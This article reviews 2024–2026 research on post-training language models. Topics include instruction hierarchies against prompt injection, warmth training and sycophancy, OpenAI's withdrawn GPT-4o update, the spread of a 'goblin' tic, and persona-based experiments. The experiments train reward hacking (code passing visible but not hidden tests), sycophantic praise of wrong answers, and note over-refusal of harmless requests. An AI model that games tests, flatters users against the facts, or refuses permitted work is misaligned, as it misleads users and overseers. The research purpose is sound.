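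Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed training models to rank instructions by source in a fixed order. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank text returned by tools such as a web browser. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, if a system prompt sets up a car sales bot, the bot should agree when a user asks it to speak Spanish, but not when a user asks it to sell a car for a dollar.

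The team at OpenAI made two kinds of training example for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

- For compatible instructions, they split a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, put the parts in messages of different rank, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
- For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if no useful answer was possible.

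They deliberately left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Resistance to them still improved by more than 30%. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a rank for developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the desired behaviour with sets. Let $B_0$ be all possible replies and $C_i$ the replies that satisfy the message of rank *i*, counting down from the highest:

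$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer asks for lower-case letters only. If the user asks for French, the model can satisfy both requests by replying in lower-case French. If the user asks for capitals, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with RL on tasks that a program can grade. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tested them on the model in training and revised them to be more effective. The program checked only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, so the grading stayed valid whatever the second model wrote. Because a model could get high rewards on many of these tasks by refusing whenever it saw a password, the team added harmless tasks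 that looked forbidden and counted refusals as failures. In one of these, the system message included a password and a note that it was not confidential.

On conflicts from outside the training data, the share of correct replies rose from 84% to 95% when system and user instructions conflicted, and from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions did. It stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer instructions. GPT-5-Mini became slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are smaller than Tülu's, perhaps because Guo and colleagues mixed in other tasks, including writing.

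### Conflicts of a new kind

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, separate a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from its constraints, such as using three bullet points. They argue that existing datasets, including OpenAI's, contain conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

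To fill the gap, they wrote 9,544 examples in which two messages each give an instruction for processing the other. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right reply is the user's message inside tags, and the wrong one is the system message with its case swapped. Short programs produce both replies for training with DPO.

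The training carried over to realistic conflicts, even though hardly anyone would send a chatbot such a pair of messages. Chen and colleagues measured this by dividing a model's score on a task with a conflict by its score on the same task without one. A model that succeeds 80% of the time without a conflict and 60% with one would get 75%. Training raised the average across four benchmarks, which include tool use and languages other than English, by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B. Training on the new examples plus part of an existing Nvidia dataset also beat training on that part alone, by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma.

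In one test, Qwen had to analyse a code repository whose README contained an installation command. The original model tried to run the command. The trained model summarised the repository and asked before installing anything.

The training examples teach a model to treat a lower-ranked message as material to process, even if the message looks like an instruction. This is right for a README file, but often wrong for a user's instructions, which usually deserve an answer. All 9,544 examples contain a conflict, and none shows a compatible instruction that the model should follow. In a few tests the models did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues regard as a sign of excessive caution. The problem seems small so far, since average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. The team did not test attacks tailored to the trained models.

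### Variety at the expense of format

Chat models often give the same reply every time, which a check on one reply at a time cannot detect. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked twelve chat models for random items such as a city, an animal or a day of the week, and sampled each request 100 times. When asked for a day of the week, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday in 80% of samples. Across 102 such requests, Gemma-3-27B averaged about six different answers per 100 samples.

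Developers normally wrap every request in the same chat template, a fixed set of markers that separate messages. The main experiments followed this practice, so they can't show how much of the repetition comes from the template and how much from the rest of post-training.

Baldelli and colleagues trained the models to give more varied answers by asking them for random numbers from specified probability distributions. They used two methods, both with LoRA. Soft-target training calculates the correct probability of every possible next token and minimises the KL divergence between those probabilities and the model's. Hard-target training is ordinary SFT on numbers drawn from the distribution. The models' answers to requests in ordinary language also became more varied. Gemma-3-27B's distinct answers rose to 40 per hundred with soft targets and 30 with hard ones. Eight of the twelve models became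 clearly more varied with either method.

The team also asked each model to write medical quiz questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A program could read an item only if it had a question, four options and a marked answer. After soft-target training, the share of readable items fell for seven of the twelve models:

| Model | Original | Soft targets | Hard targets |
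|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 21.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.9% | 76.7% | 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.6% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 0% | 3.9% |

Two of the seven lost only about 2 points, and two others had struggled with the format from the start. The damage was clearest in GPT-OSS-20B and the 4B and 27B Gemma models, which had produced almost perfect items before. Other models improved, such as Gemma-3-1B, which went from 19.7% to 61.6% with soft targets and to 94.0% with hard ones.

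One possible cause is that varied random choices require probability to be spread over many tokens, while an exact format requires near-certainty about each token. If an item contains 30 tokens that must be exactly right and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, about 74% of items will be readable. At 95% per token, only about 21% will be. Training that spreads probability over more tokens could therefore make many items unreadable while making each token only slightly less accurate. But the models did not simply become more random everywhere, because after soft-target training eleven of the twelve predicted ordinary text at least as well as before.

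With soft targets, the average estimated score on the GSM8K maths benchmark also fell, from 49% to 32% under strict scoring and from 65% to 53% under scoring that is more flexible about how the model presents its answer. The larger drop under strict scoring suggests that some of the loss was in format and some in arithmetic.

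## Chatbots trained to sound warm

Companies train chatbots to sound friendly because many people use them for advice and companionship. Maiya and colleagues trained personas, including a loving one, that stayed consistent under pressure, but did not check their accuracy in conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the accuracy of five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. After training on warmer replies, the models made more mistakes, and some did much worse when the user sounded sad.

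### Rewriting 3,667 replies

Ibrahim and colleagues define a warm reply as one that leads users to infer good intentions. Such replies tend to contain empathy, informal language, validation and words such as "we". The researchers expected warmth to reduce accuracy because people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and models learn from what people write.

Their data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 user conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted the conversations into six types, including factual questions, creative requests and refusals, and sampled equally from each. This gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in the style of the user's closest friend, with instructions to keep all the facts. The team checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals.

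They used SFT to train Llama-3.1 in its 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to compare how probable a reply is after two kinds of opening:

$$\text{warmth} = \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{"My friend said"}) - \log P(\text{reply} \mid \text{"The stranger said"})$$

The full measure also includes other pairs of this kind, such as a mentor and an examiner. Human raters confirmed that the tuned models sounded warmer. Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then levelled off, so the team tested each model after the second epoch.

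The test questions came from four sets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the team reworded as questions about a relative. The team took 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth set, Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar claims. The models answered in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o marked the answers. On a sample of replies, its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86%.

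### How many more errors

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets.

The team then added unrelated personal remarks to the questions. When the user wrote something like "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference on average.

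In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', which Ibrahim and colleagues count as greater sycophancy. But across the same range of personal remarks, the gap was already 7.6 points when the user suggested nothing, so the wrong suggestion accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points.

### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

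The article's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than most of these averages, and the article never defines the range. The likely source is a table in the preprint of the study. There, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, list the gap for each model in 18 situations, averaged over the four question sets. Some of those gaps, in percentage points, are:

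| Model | Plain question | Sad user | Wrong suggestion | Sad user and wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Only about a third of the 90 combinations of model and situation show a gap of at least 10 points, and most of those involve Mistral-Small or Qwen. The range in the abstract therefore seems to describe the larger gaps. These gaps are averages, so the gap on a single question set could be even larger.

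In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) restated the figure as "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with percentages. In the table's worst case, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36% of the original accuracy.

The averages also hide large differences between models. When the user was sad, the gap widened for Qwen and both Llamas but narrowed for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The warm Llama-8B was almost as accurate as the original on plain questions but 13 points less accurate than the original when the user was sad, so a developer who tested it only on plain questions would have missed the problem.

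### Four controls

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth training had caused general damage to the models, using MMLU for knowledge and GSM8K for maths. Scores hardly changed, except on MMLU, where Llama-8B fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o lost about 2 points. The warm models refused harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark, about as often as the originals did. So a general loss of knowledge, reasoning or safety training is unlikely for most of the models. However, MMLU is multiple choice, so it could miss errors that appear only in free conversation.

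Warm replies might also have contained more errors because they were shorter, averaging 734 characters while the original ones averaged 877. Errors rose by 0.32 points for every 100 characters fewer, so the difference in length would explain about half a point. After adjustment for length, the increase in errors was still 6.99 points.

The third control tested whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have raised error rates, whatever the tone of the replies. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained "cold" versions of Qwen, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than those of the warm models. So for these three models, the conversations alone can't explain the warm versions' higher error rates.

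But a cold style isn't neutral. The cold Llama-70B answered 85.4% of plain questions correctly, up from 78.3%, so direct answers may be inherently more accurate. That gain could hide a loss from fine-tuning. The team also needed a lower learning rate for the cold GPT-4o than for the warm one, and did not make a cold version of Mistral-Small, which had the widest gap on plain questions.

Finally, they put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of changing the weights. With this prompt, Qwen's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.5% on plain questions, and from 78.8% to 69.5% when the user suggested a wrong answer. Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5% on plain questions and barely changed when the user suggested a wrong answer. So a warm manner can reduce accuracy without any change to the weights, but not in every model.

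### Fine-tuning without a change of tone

The obvious missing comparison is a model trained on the same conversations with their original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied it. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. One version of each learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

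| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| GSM8K | 68% | 55% | 60% |
| Empathy in counselling replies (1–5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data and the tests, because ShareGPT consists of long conversations and most of the tests are single questions.

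To see how this fits with the cold models, it helps to treat the change in accuracy as a simple sum:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{effect of the conversations} + \text{effect of the tone}$$

The Oxford experiments show that a warm tone is worse than a cold one, but they don't measure how large the first term is. Shi and colleagues measured it directly and found that it accounts for nearly all of the loss in their models.

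Their result may not apply to the Oxford models, because their own models were small and they trained them on about ten times as many conversations, at twice the learning rate. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on larger models, which fine-tuning may harm less. The original replies also came from an older ChatGPT, while GPT-4o wrote the warm ones, so the two training sets may differ in quality as well as tone.

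Shi and colleagues also used different tests. TruthfulQA and MedQA were multiple choice, a format in which the Oxford models had mostly kept their scores. TriviaQA required the exact answer, which can penalise a chatty reply that is correct. They did not test these ShareGPT models with sad users or false suggestions about facts, where several Oxford models did worst. The critique therefore weakens the claim that warmth causes the whole 7-point average, but leaves open how much warmth adds when a user is upset or mistaken.

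Researchers could settle this fairly simply by training the larger models on the original replies and repeating the Oxford tests, including those with sad users. A developer who tunes a model for tone can make the same comparison by training one version on the original replies and another on the rewritten ones.

### Two possible causes

If warmth itself does make a model's answers worse, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that models learn from human writing, in which people are often less direct when they are being kind. The other is that models are trained on human preferences, and raters may reward a warm reply over a correct one. In both cases the model would already link warmth with agreement, and fine-tuning would strengthen the link.

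This fits the idea that a persona is the model's inference about who is speaking. If the training replies sound like a close friend's, the model may also learn a friend's reluctance to contradict. The rewritten replies were supposed to contain the same facts as the originals, so the data should not have taught the errors directly, although a check of 50 messages could have missed some replies that introduced errors.

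Nobody has tested either cause. All five Oxford models had already been through post-training, so the results can't distinguish the influence of human writing from that of raters. Warmth training on base models, which have had no preference training, would help. If their accuracy fell by as much, raters could not be the main cause.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

The Oxford team found refusal rates almost unchanged, but Cheung and Yang (2026) argue in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training weakens safety. They applied the Oxford rewriting method to four smaller models and gave each one 300 harmful requests. The table shows how often the models failed to refuse, and its last two columns cover the proposed remedy.

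| Model | Original | Warm replies | Blunt users only | Blunt users and calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |

Warmth training made two models less safe on this test and two safer. On a second test, which included attempts to persuade or mislead the model, one became less safe, two became safer and one did not change. The evidence supports the claim that warmth training can weaken safety in some models, which is narrower than the paper's claim.

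Much of the disagreement with the Oxford study comes from the tests. AdvBench's requests are openly harmful, and four of the five Oxford models refused at least 95% of them before training. Such an easy test reveals little about how models handle disguised requests or pressure from users. Cheung and Yang's models started out much less safe, so their scores had room to rise or fall. Their Llama model refused almost nothing at first, apparently because it was the base version, and almost any training on an assistant's replies would make such a model refuse more.

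The scoring also differs. For the AdvBench test, GPT-4o judged whether a reply began to help. Cheung and Yang counted a reply as harmful unless it contained one of a set of standard refusal phrases. Training for tone changes how a model phrases a refusal, so it could change this count without changing how often the model refuses. Their training was also stronger, with a learning rate 20 times higher and up to five epochs.

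In ordinary warm training data, a friendly reply nearly always goes along with the request, so a model may learn friendliness and compliance together. To separate the two in their training data, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages to show low agreeableness, a personality trait that involves scepticism, bluntness and resistance to social pressure. GPT-4o then wrote replies that stayed warm and calm without giving in to the user's tone.

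Across four models and two tests, models trained this way were safer than ordinary warm models in seven of eight comparisons. Three of those seven differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In another experiment, with mental health conversations, the method did better in all eight comparisons. Rewriting only the user's side often produced the safest model, but it left two of the four models less warm than the originals.

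The reason the method works is less clear. Cheung and Yang suspected that warmth training links the model's internal representations of warmth and compliance, but they found that ordinary warmth training reduced the overlap between the two in all four models. Some of the benefit may instead come from the instructions for the calm replies, which told GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests where necessary and avoid sycophantic agreement. Small differences should also be treated with caution, since the untuned Qwen failed to refuse 40% of requests in one experiment and 51% in another.

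The remedy may not help with accuracy. Cheung and Yang did not repeat the Oxford tests of factual errors and agreement with false beliefs. Their models scored 1.5 to 3.9 points below the originals on MMLU.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by matching the tone to the request. They collected 4,803 examples from sources that resembled their tests and gave each source a tone, which was direct for maths, logic and legal questions, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for medical and safety questions, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they also trained models on the same prompts with only warm answers.

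Both versions kept most of their accuracy. On TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, for example, no model lost more than 4 points. The clearest difference was on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise indicates is true. The average score fell from 50% to 35% with warm answers to everything but was 52% with matched tones. These results suggest that using warmth everywhere can make a model less honest, although Shi and colleagues argue that warmth is not the root cause of the damage.

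The close match between the training data and the tests probably helped the models keep their accuracy, since several training sources were the training splits of the test sets. The models may also have stayed accurate partly because they did not become much warmer. On the counselling test, uniform warmth had raised the average empathy score from 3.7 to 4.3 with ShareGPT data, but it left the score at about 3.6 with the new data. Other empathy scores did improve, usually more with uniform warmth than with matched tones.

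Shi and colleagues also used RL to reward empathy directly. A language model scored Qwen2.5-7B's replies for understanding the user, expressing warmth and meeting unspoken needs. The reward included a smaller term for general quality, which covered accuracy but did not compare replies with reference answers. Empathy on the counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK from 26% to 20%. Maths did not change and MedQA improved slightly. This was a single run on one model, but it suggests that rewarding general quality does little to prevent factual errors. A stronger safeguard would be to check some answers against known facts while rewarding empathy in others.

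Ibrahim and colleagues propose something similar, either rewarding warmth and accuracy together or using examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They did not test either idea.

Asking for accuracy in a system prompt can instead make chatbots too cold. *FIGS* (2026) reports a test of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations that call for either disagreement or support. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but the models also failed more often to acknowledge feelings or views that deserved support. In a smaller test with four of the models, two still had this problem when the prompt explicitly allowed warmth.

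### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

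OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update was meant to improve the model's default personality and that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail. In OpenAI's RL stage, several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the total reward is in effect a weighted sum of those scores.

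The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial by itself, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest reply. If the main signal has a weight of 0.6 and users' ratings 0.4, the combined score is 0.68 for the honest reply and 0.72 for the flattering one, so training favours flattery.

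OpenAI's account somewhat supports the idea that human ratings reward agreement over accuracy. It is weaker evidence about warmth itself, because the update changed several things at once and OpenAI did not publish separate results for each change or any figures for factual errors. The Oxford models learned only from rewritten replies, with no reward from users, so the similar behaviour in the two cases may have different causes.

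The usual tests did not detect the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor safeguard because the new reward signal also came from users' approval. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good.

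Afterwards, the company said it would test for sycophancy before releasing models and let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and users' ratings were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and list known limitations when announcing even small changes. It said it would also change how it used feedback in training so that models favoured users' long-term satisfaction.

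## OpenAI's goblin habit and how trained habits spread between contexts

OpenAI intended the April 2025 update to change ChatGPT's default personality. Later that year, training for a single optional personality gave its models a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, mostly in metaphors, and the habit spread to conversations that didn't use that personality. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI found the cause. Developers often train a model under one system prompt and expect the effects to be limited to that prompt. Later experiments have tried to work out when they are.

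### One personality, most of the goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish how often either word appeared, so both may still have been rare. The company was not especially alarmed at the time.

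The habit grew with GPT-5.4 and was now clearly concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, each of which had its own system prompt. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy prompt partly explains this. It described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and instructed the model to undercut pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI published do not mention creatures.

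OpenAI had also used RL to strengthen the Nerdy personality, with a reward for responses that suited it. The team used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from this training on the same task, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher. The reward was a proxy for a playful style, and creature metaphors scored well on it, which nobody had intended.

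### Two routes to other conversations

A third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy personality, even though that reward applied only within it. OpenAI gives two explanations, and the first has better evidence.

The first is transfer during RL. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. To use invented figures, if the rate with the prompt rose from 2% to 6%, the rate without it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06%. If the model had learned the habit only as a response to the Nerdy prompt, the rate without the prompt would have stayed flat.

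Equal relative growth fits the idea that the odds of a persona are its default odds multiplied by the effect of the system prompt. If training triples the default odds of a goblin, the rate roughly triples with and without the prompt, as long as goblins are rare. If training triples only the effect of the prompt, the rate without the prompt stays the same. So the Nerdy reward seems to have changed the model's default behaviour as well as its response to one prompt. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reward, though, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

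The second explanation is that OpenAI reused the model's outputs as SFT data. Training on outputs that contain stray goblins makes a model mention them more often, and its new outputs can then add more goblins to the next round of training data.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. These findings show that a feedback loop was possible, but the size of its effect is unknown because OpenAI published neither a count of the examples nor a test with them removed.

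### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Most of the mentions had come from that personality, so they could fall without any change to the model's weights. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. By then the habit was part of the model's default behaviour, however it had arisen.

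Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

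As with the flattery in GPT-4o, people noticed this habit before any standard evaluation detected it. OpenAI's account is good evidence that a habit can spread from one system prompt to others, but it covers only one habit and one company's models. To find out what makes a habit spread, researchers need to train it under many different prompts, and they need a way to measure how far each prompt moves a model from its default persona.

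### The default persona inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and collected 1,200 replies per character to 240 questions. They averaged the activations over each character's replies to get a vector for that character, and used replies to the same questions with no assigned character to get a vector for the default assistant.

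The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default vector and the average of the character vectors:

$$v = \mu_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu_i$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the vector for character *i*. The position of a reply along the axis shows how assistant-like the model's current persona is.

Lu and colleagues also found evidence for the axis without this subtraction. They used a standard statistical method to find the dimension along which the characters differed most, leaving out the default assistant. In all three models, that dimension ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as reviewers and consultants, and the default assistant fell close to the reviewers and consultants. The base version of Gemma had nearly the same dimensions, so the model probably learned them in pretraining.

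Moving the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was prompted to act as a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. When its activations were moved away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Ordinary conversation can move a model away from its default persona too. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its default persona.

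Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position τ on the axis and corrects any activation *h* that falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation at position 3 along *v* gets 2*v* added, which brings it up to 5, while one at position 7 does not change. Capping activations in some of the middle and later layers cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Capping would presumably also weaken a personality that the developer wants, so it would not have solved OpenAI's problem of keeping a playful style within one context.

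### Narrowness and persona distance

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took up that problem in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They propose that a model's default persona influences its replies under every system prompt, and that a prompt describing a noir detective, for example, adds a local persona on top. If a training prompt leaves the model close to its default, fine-tuning changes the default persona and the new habit spreads to other prompts. If the prompt takes the model far from its default, fine-tuning mostly changes the local persona and the habit stays with that prompt.

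A small experiment suggested the idea. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. This behavior partly persisted when they added a prompt telling the model to refuse such requests. The model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none.

For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained four habits, each under 15 different system prompts:

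- **Goblins.** Qwen3-4B wrote replies to varied requests under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an order to always include a goblin. The team kept the replies that did.
- **Short reasoning.** The training examples were correct but brief solutions to maths problems.
- **Sycophancy.** In training, the user proposed a correct answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praised it. In testing, the user's answer was wrong.
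- **Reward hacking.** This means getting a high score without doing the task. In the coding tests, it meant writing code that passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

They did this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a separate LoRA run for each combination, which produced 120 tuned models. They then tested every model under its training prompt and under other prompts.

Narrowness is the rate of the habit under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others:

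$$\Delta(s_{\text{train}}) = B(s_{\text{train}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B(s_j)$$

Here $B(s)$ is how often the trained model shows the habit under system prompt *s*, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the other prompts, excluding any that ask for the habit. For example, after Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56.0% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Its narrowness was 16.6 percentage points, so the habit had spread widely. A model that mentioned goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and never elsewhere would have a narrowness of 60 points. A model that never learned the habit would score zero, so interpreting the measure also requires the rates.

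Persona distance measures how much a system prompt changes the model's internal state before any of this training. The team put each prompt in front of 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the activations at the last token before the reply. Averaging over so many passages removes most of the effect of their subject matter and leaves the effect of the prompt. If μ(*s*) is the resulting vector for prompt *s*, the distance is

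$$d(s) = 1 - \cos\big(\mu(s),\, \mu(\text{default})\big)$$

averaged over a band of middle layers. The default vector comes from the same procedure with no added system prompt. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a prompt that leaves the model in its default state has a distance of 0.

Habits trained under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. Averaged across the four habits, the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Rank correlations, which are less affected by extreme values, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47.

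These correlations are useful, given that measuring distance requires no fine-tuning. A developer could, for instance, use distance to choose between two draft personality prompts. But there are only 15 data points per habit for each model, and the strength of the relationship varied between habits. Zhao and colleagues therefore present distance as a guide to which training prompts will keep a habit narrower, not as a forecast of how far a particular habit will spread.

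### Which part of the input carries the habit

The persona hierarchy model also predicts that a habit will be narrow if it depends on the system prompt, which varies between contexts. A habit that depends on the formatting markers that open the assistant's turn should appear everywhere, because those markers are the same in every conversation.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They gave the same input to the tuned model and the original, then replaced the tuned model's activations with the original's at one layer and one part of the input. If the habit weakens, the replaced activations helped produce it.

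Patching the system prompt greatly reduced goblin mentions for narrow goblin habits, while patching the markers did little. For the habit trained under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the markers greatly reduced mentions and patching the system prompt did little. Reward hacking followed the same overall trend, although the markers mattered for most of the reward-hacking models. In the model trained to hack under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the markers at layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

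The patch changes the models' behaviour, which is evidence of a real difference inside them. It is less clear that the markers hold the default persona, because they come after the system prompt and their activations can include information from it. Most of the hacking also remained after that single patch.

### Earlier training makes later habits spread

Developers usually train a model in several stages. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by training a habit with no system prompt, then training it again under a more distinctive prompt. They repeated the second stage with three prompts and averaged the results. Adding the first stage reduced narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8 for goblins and from 51.0 to 5.8 for reward hacking. The table shows how often the habits appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

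| Habit | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
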